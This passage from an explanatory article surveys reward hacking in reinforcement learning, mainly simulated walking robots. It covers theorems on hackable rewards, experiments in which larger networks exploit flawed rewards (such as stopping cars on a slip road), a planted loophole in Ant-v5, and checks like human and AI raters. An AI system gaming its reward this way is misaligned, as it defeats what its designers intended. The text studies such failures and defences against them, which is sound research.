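In an invented example, the official reward gives 10 points to walking, 10 to hopping backwards and 0 to lying down, while the designer would give them 10, 4 and 0. The official reward ties walking with hopping, and the designer prefers walking, but no two of these policies are ranked in opposite orders. A fourth policy, which walks in 80% of episodes and lies down in the rest, is worth 8 points on both scales. Hopping scores above it under the official reward, 10 to 8, but below it on the designer's scale, 4 to 8, so the ranking of these two policies is reversed.

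With only the first three policies, the official reward would have been safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always some safe reward that is neither flat nor equivalent to the intended one. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the policies or the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

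The staircase is a real reversal, since the roll earned more reward but the walk was closer to what the designers wanted. Still, the theorem is a weak guide to which loopholes matter. Its proof assumes a finite setting, but simulated bodies move through a continuum of states. The definition treats every reversal alike, so a humanoid that creeps a few centimetres counts as much as one that rolls upstairs. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies involved. The theorem does give reason to expect that some loophole will remain after each patch, unless the patched reward ranks policies exactly as the designer would.

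Their example of a cleaning robot shows more clearly when an omission is harmless. If three rooms matter equally, a reward for cleaning two of them is safe, but a reward for cleaning only one is not, because a robot that cleans that room outscores a robot that cleans the other two. HumanoidBench's walking formula leaves out the feet, the arms and the direction the robot faces, which together probably matter to most viewers at least as much as speed.

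### Whether stronger learners exploit more

Pan and colleagues tested nine deliberately flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, the official reward rose with size while the true reward fell, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. For example, one policy controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

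The kind of mistake seems to have mattered. Trouble arose with one of the four rewards that gave the right quantities the wrong weights, and with three of the four that replaced one quantity with another. The ninth reward measured speed only near the junction, and it also failed. The locomotion cases loosely fit this pattern. The 2017 running contest set its ligament penalty far too low, but nobody has linked an exploit to that. The roll and the backward hop both come from rewarding speed instead of walking. With so few cases, this evidence is only suggestive.

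None of the nine tasks involved locomotion, and no row in the table comes from an experiment that varied the learner's strength. The cases offer mixed hints about whether stronger learners exploit more. Zhang and colleagues found the HalfCheetah cartwheel by tuning an existing algorithm to perform better. On the stairs, the method that could set all 56 joints freely found the roll, while the method restricted to human-like movement did not. But on HumanoidBench's crawling task, the strongest learner scored too high to have been using the exploit of rocking in place. A stronger learner gets closer to whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the effect depends on whether the designer would accept that behaviour.

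*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that as language models get better at writing rewards, the gap between score and naturalness will widen unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. But the study did not vary the language model, so it can't show that the gap grows.

### Correlation holds only near familiar gaits

A designer might defend speed as a stand-in because, among ordinary gaits, faster progress usually means better walking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a hackable reward on this idea. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a person's usual behaviour. A stand-in reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the commands it gives. Such a stand-in is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than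 the base policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this standard less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and proves that its own repaired rewards meet it. Whether a behavior counts as a hack depends on the choice of base policy. A flailing HumanoidBench robot would be an improvement if the base policy leaves the robot collapsed, but a hack if the base policy makes it walk.

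Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If both gains are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (official gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy visits each situation by how often the base policy does, averaging that ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting one. If r is 0.8, the official gain is 1, and the new policy keeps to situations that fill half of the base policy's time, the ratio is 2 and χ² is 1, so the true gain is at least 0.5. If the new policy keeps to situations that fill only a tenth of the base policy's time, χ² is 9 and the lower bound on the true gain falls to −1, which allows a serious loss.

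The theorem assumes that the new policy only enters situations the base policy also visits. If the base policy is a walker, a humanoid rolling upstairs violates that assumption, and the bound provides no protection. This matches what happened, since a correlation between the official and true rewards among walkers gives no information about rolling. Correlation was little protection in Pan and colleagues' experiments either, where the two rewards stayed positively correlated in most cases of hacking.

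Following the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised distance from the base policy. On a traffic task, this gave a true reward of −1,150, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for a policy trained on the flawed reward alone. These are medians of five runs, with the best penalty strength chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. They did not test walking bodies. The closest equivalent in locomotion is training on human motion, which also keeps a policy close to familiar behaviour and also reduced return somewhat.

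### A loophole planted in Ant-v5

The true reward is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell how much harm an exploit does or whether a defence has worked. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) avoided this problem by planting their own loopholes. One was in Ant-v5, the Gymnasium task with a four-legged walker. Whenever the total contact force exceeded 400 and forward speed exceeded 3.5, the reward increased by ten times the contact force. The bonus imitates a motion sensor overloaded by hard footfalls. It adds at least 4,000 points in a single step, while running at that speed earns only a few.

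Opryshko and colleagues then trained TD3 ten times with the bonus and ten times without it, and scored both groups without the bonus. The group trained with it ended with a lower true return, so the loophole made the walking worse as well as inflating the score. The researchers suggest that chasing steps that had once produced large forces is a brittle strategy and doesn't lead to a stable gait.

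The defence checks each new experience whose reward differs clearly from what a learned reward model predicts. It trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores the resulting behaviour using the learner's existing estimates of reward. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. When those estimates are within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can leave the copy trained with it at most 2ε worse than the other copy. On Ant, the defended learner performed about as well as the one that never saw the bonus, though training took three times as long.

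A simpler defence did nearly as well there. The researchers fitted a reward model to early, random movement, froze it, and trained the policy on its predictions instead of the real reward. On average this matched training without the bonus. In one of the ten runs, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true performance collapsed while its predicted return rose far above the achievable range.

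They also tested whether a penalty for leaving a safe policy could have worked, though only in small grid worlds. In one, no strength of penalty ranked the ideal policy above both the safe policy and the exploiting one in any of ten runs. The ideal policy was too far from the safe one, so a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also stopped the improvement.

Unlike most exploits in the table, the planted bonus makes the reward jump by thousands of points, which a reward model fitted to earlier movement will not have predicted. A humanoid hopping backwards, for example, gets the same reward the formula has always given for that speed. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method lets an exploit through if the learned estimates already assign it a high value. They also defined true return as the standard Ant reward, which has no term for gait.

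### The case for patching

Penalty-heavy rewards do produce robots that walk. Rudin and colleagues ran their ANYmal policy on the real machine, the small Solo-12 climbed stairs, and the Unitree Go2 trained with the heat penalty walked for almost three hours. Bora, whose own robot exists only in simulation, cites a humanoid that walked in the real world without further training there. These are the policies that survived tuning, so we can't tell from them how many rounds of patching each one took. But a designer who needs a working robot only needs a reward that is good enough for the policies training actually finds, not one that is safe against every conceivable policy.

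Several of the cases also look bad only by a standard that the benchmark never set. HumanoidBench rewards forward speed and an upright body, and the organisers of the prosthetics contest gave second place to a hopping skeleton. An ugly gait may not matter to someone comparing two learning algorithms. This defence is weaker for HumanoidBench, where the human raters mostly did not think the robot had walked or crawled at all.

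Publication bias can make exploits look either more or less common than they are. Few papers on a successful gait mention that someone looked for exploits and found none, but Dharna and colleagues point out that most stories of surprising behaviour circulate informally and are never published.

Two studies record cases in which nothing went wrong. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards did no harm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters marked 75 clips as showing a completed task and found only 11 of those (15%) clearly unnatural. Hardly any of the 75 can have shown humanoids, given the low marks on HumanoidBench, and the 15% can't be read as a frequency because of how the researchers chose the clips. Estimating how often exploits occur would require defining an exploit in advance and checking every training run.

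### Checks that do not use the reward

Of the available checks, only a hardware trial tests the simulator itself. Fey and colleagues used one to discover that a throwing policy trained in an uncorrected simulator could not throw on the real robot. But hardware trials take up robot time and sometimes break parts. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot. They cite a review of about 150 ways of verifying robot policies, which found that the more available checks tend to be less credible. Muscle-driven skeletons have no hardware, so their designers compare them with recordings of people. A hardware trial also would not reveal an exploit that works on a real robot, as hopping backwards might.

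A person watching a video would notice the hop immediately. Human ratings are the most direct check on strange movement, but raters can't see a hot motor or a force of 3,000 newtons. They are also less consistent when rating naturalness than completion. When raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* unknowingly saw a clip again, they gave the same completion mark 84% of the time and the same naturalness mark 62% of the time. Rechecking only the clips they were unsure about would not have helped much, since their low-confidence marks were no further from the benchmark score than their medium-confidence ones.

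AI judges are cheaper but have so far performed worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that their four vision-language models favoured jerky movement because energetic limb movement looks like confident walking. The models largely agreed (average rank correlation 0.76), so averaging their scores would probably not cancel the bias. For robot arms, Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen AI judges scored 0.77 at telling success from failure, where guessing scores 0.5.

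Testing policies under held-out conditions exposes overfitting, as it did in table tennis, but it doesn't expose a gait that works under all of them, like the hop in the prosthetics contest. Holding out a measurement can be more useful. Average forward speed, for example, would expose a policy that rocks in place. But if researchers start selecting policies by that measurement, it becomes another proxy that a policy can satisfy in unintended ways.

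Longer episodes catch behaviour that causes problems only later. The robot that dived at a box could not have reached a second target, and a 20-second test ends before a motor overheats. Longer episodes also reveal slow errors, such as the drift of a humanoid told to stand still. They don't catch exploits that a robot can sustain, since one that can hop backwards for 20 seconds may be able to do so for an hour.
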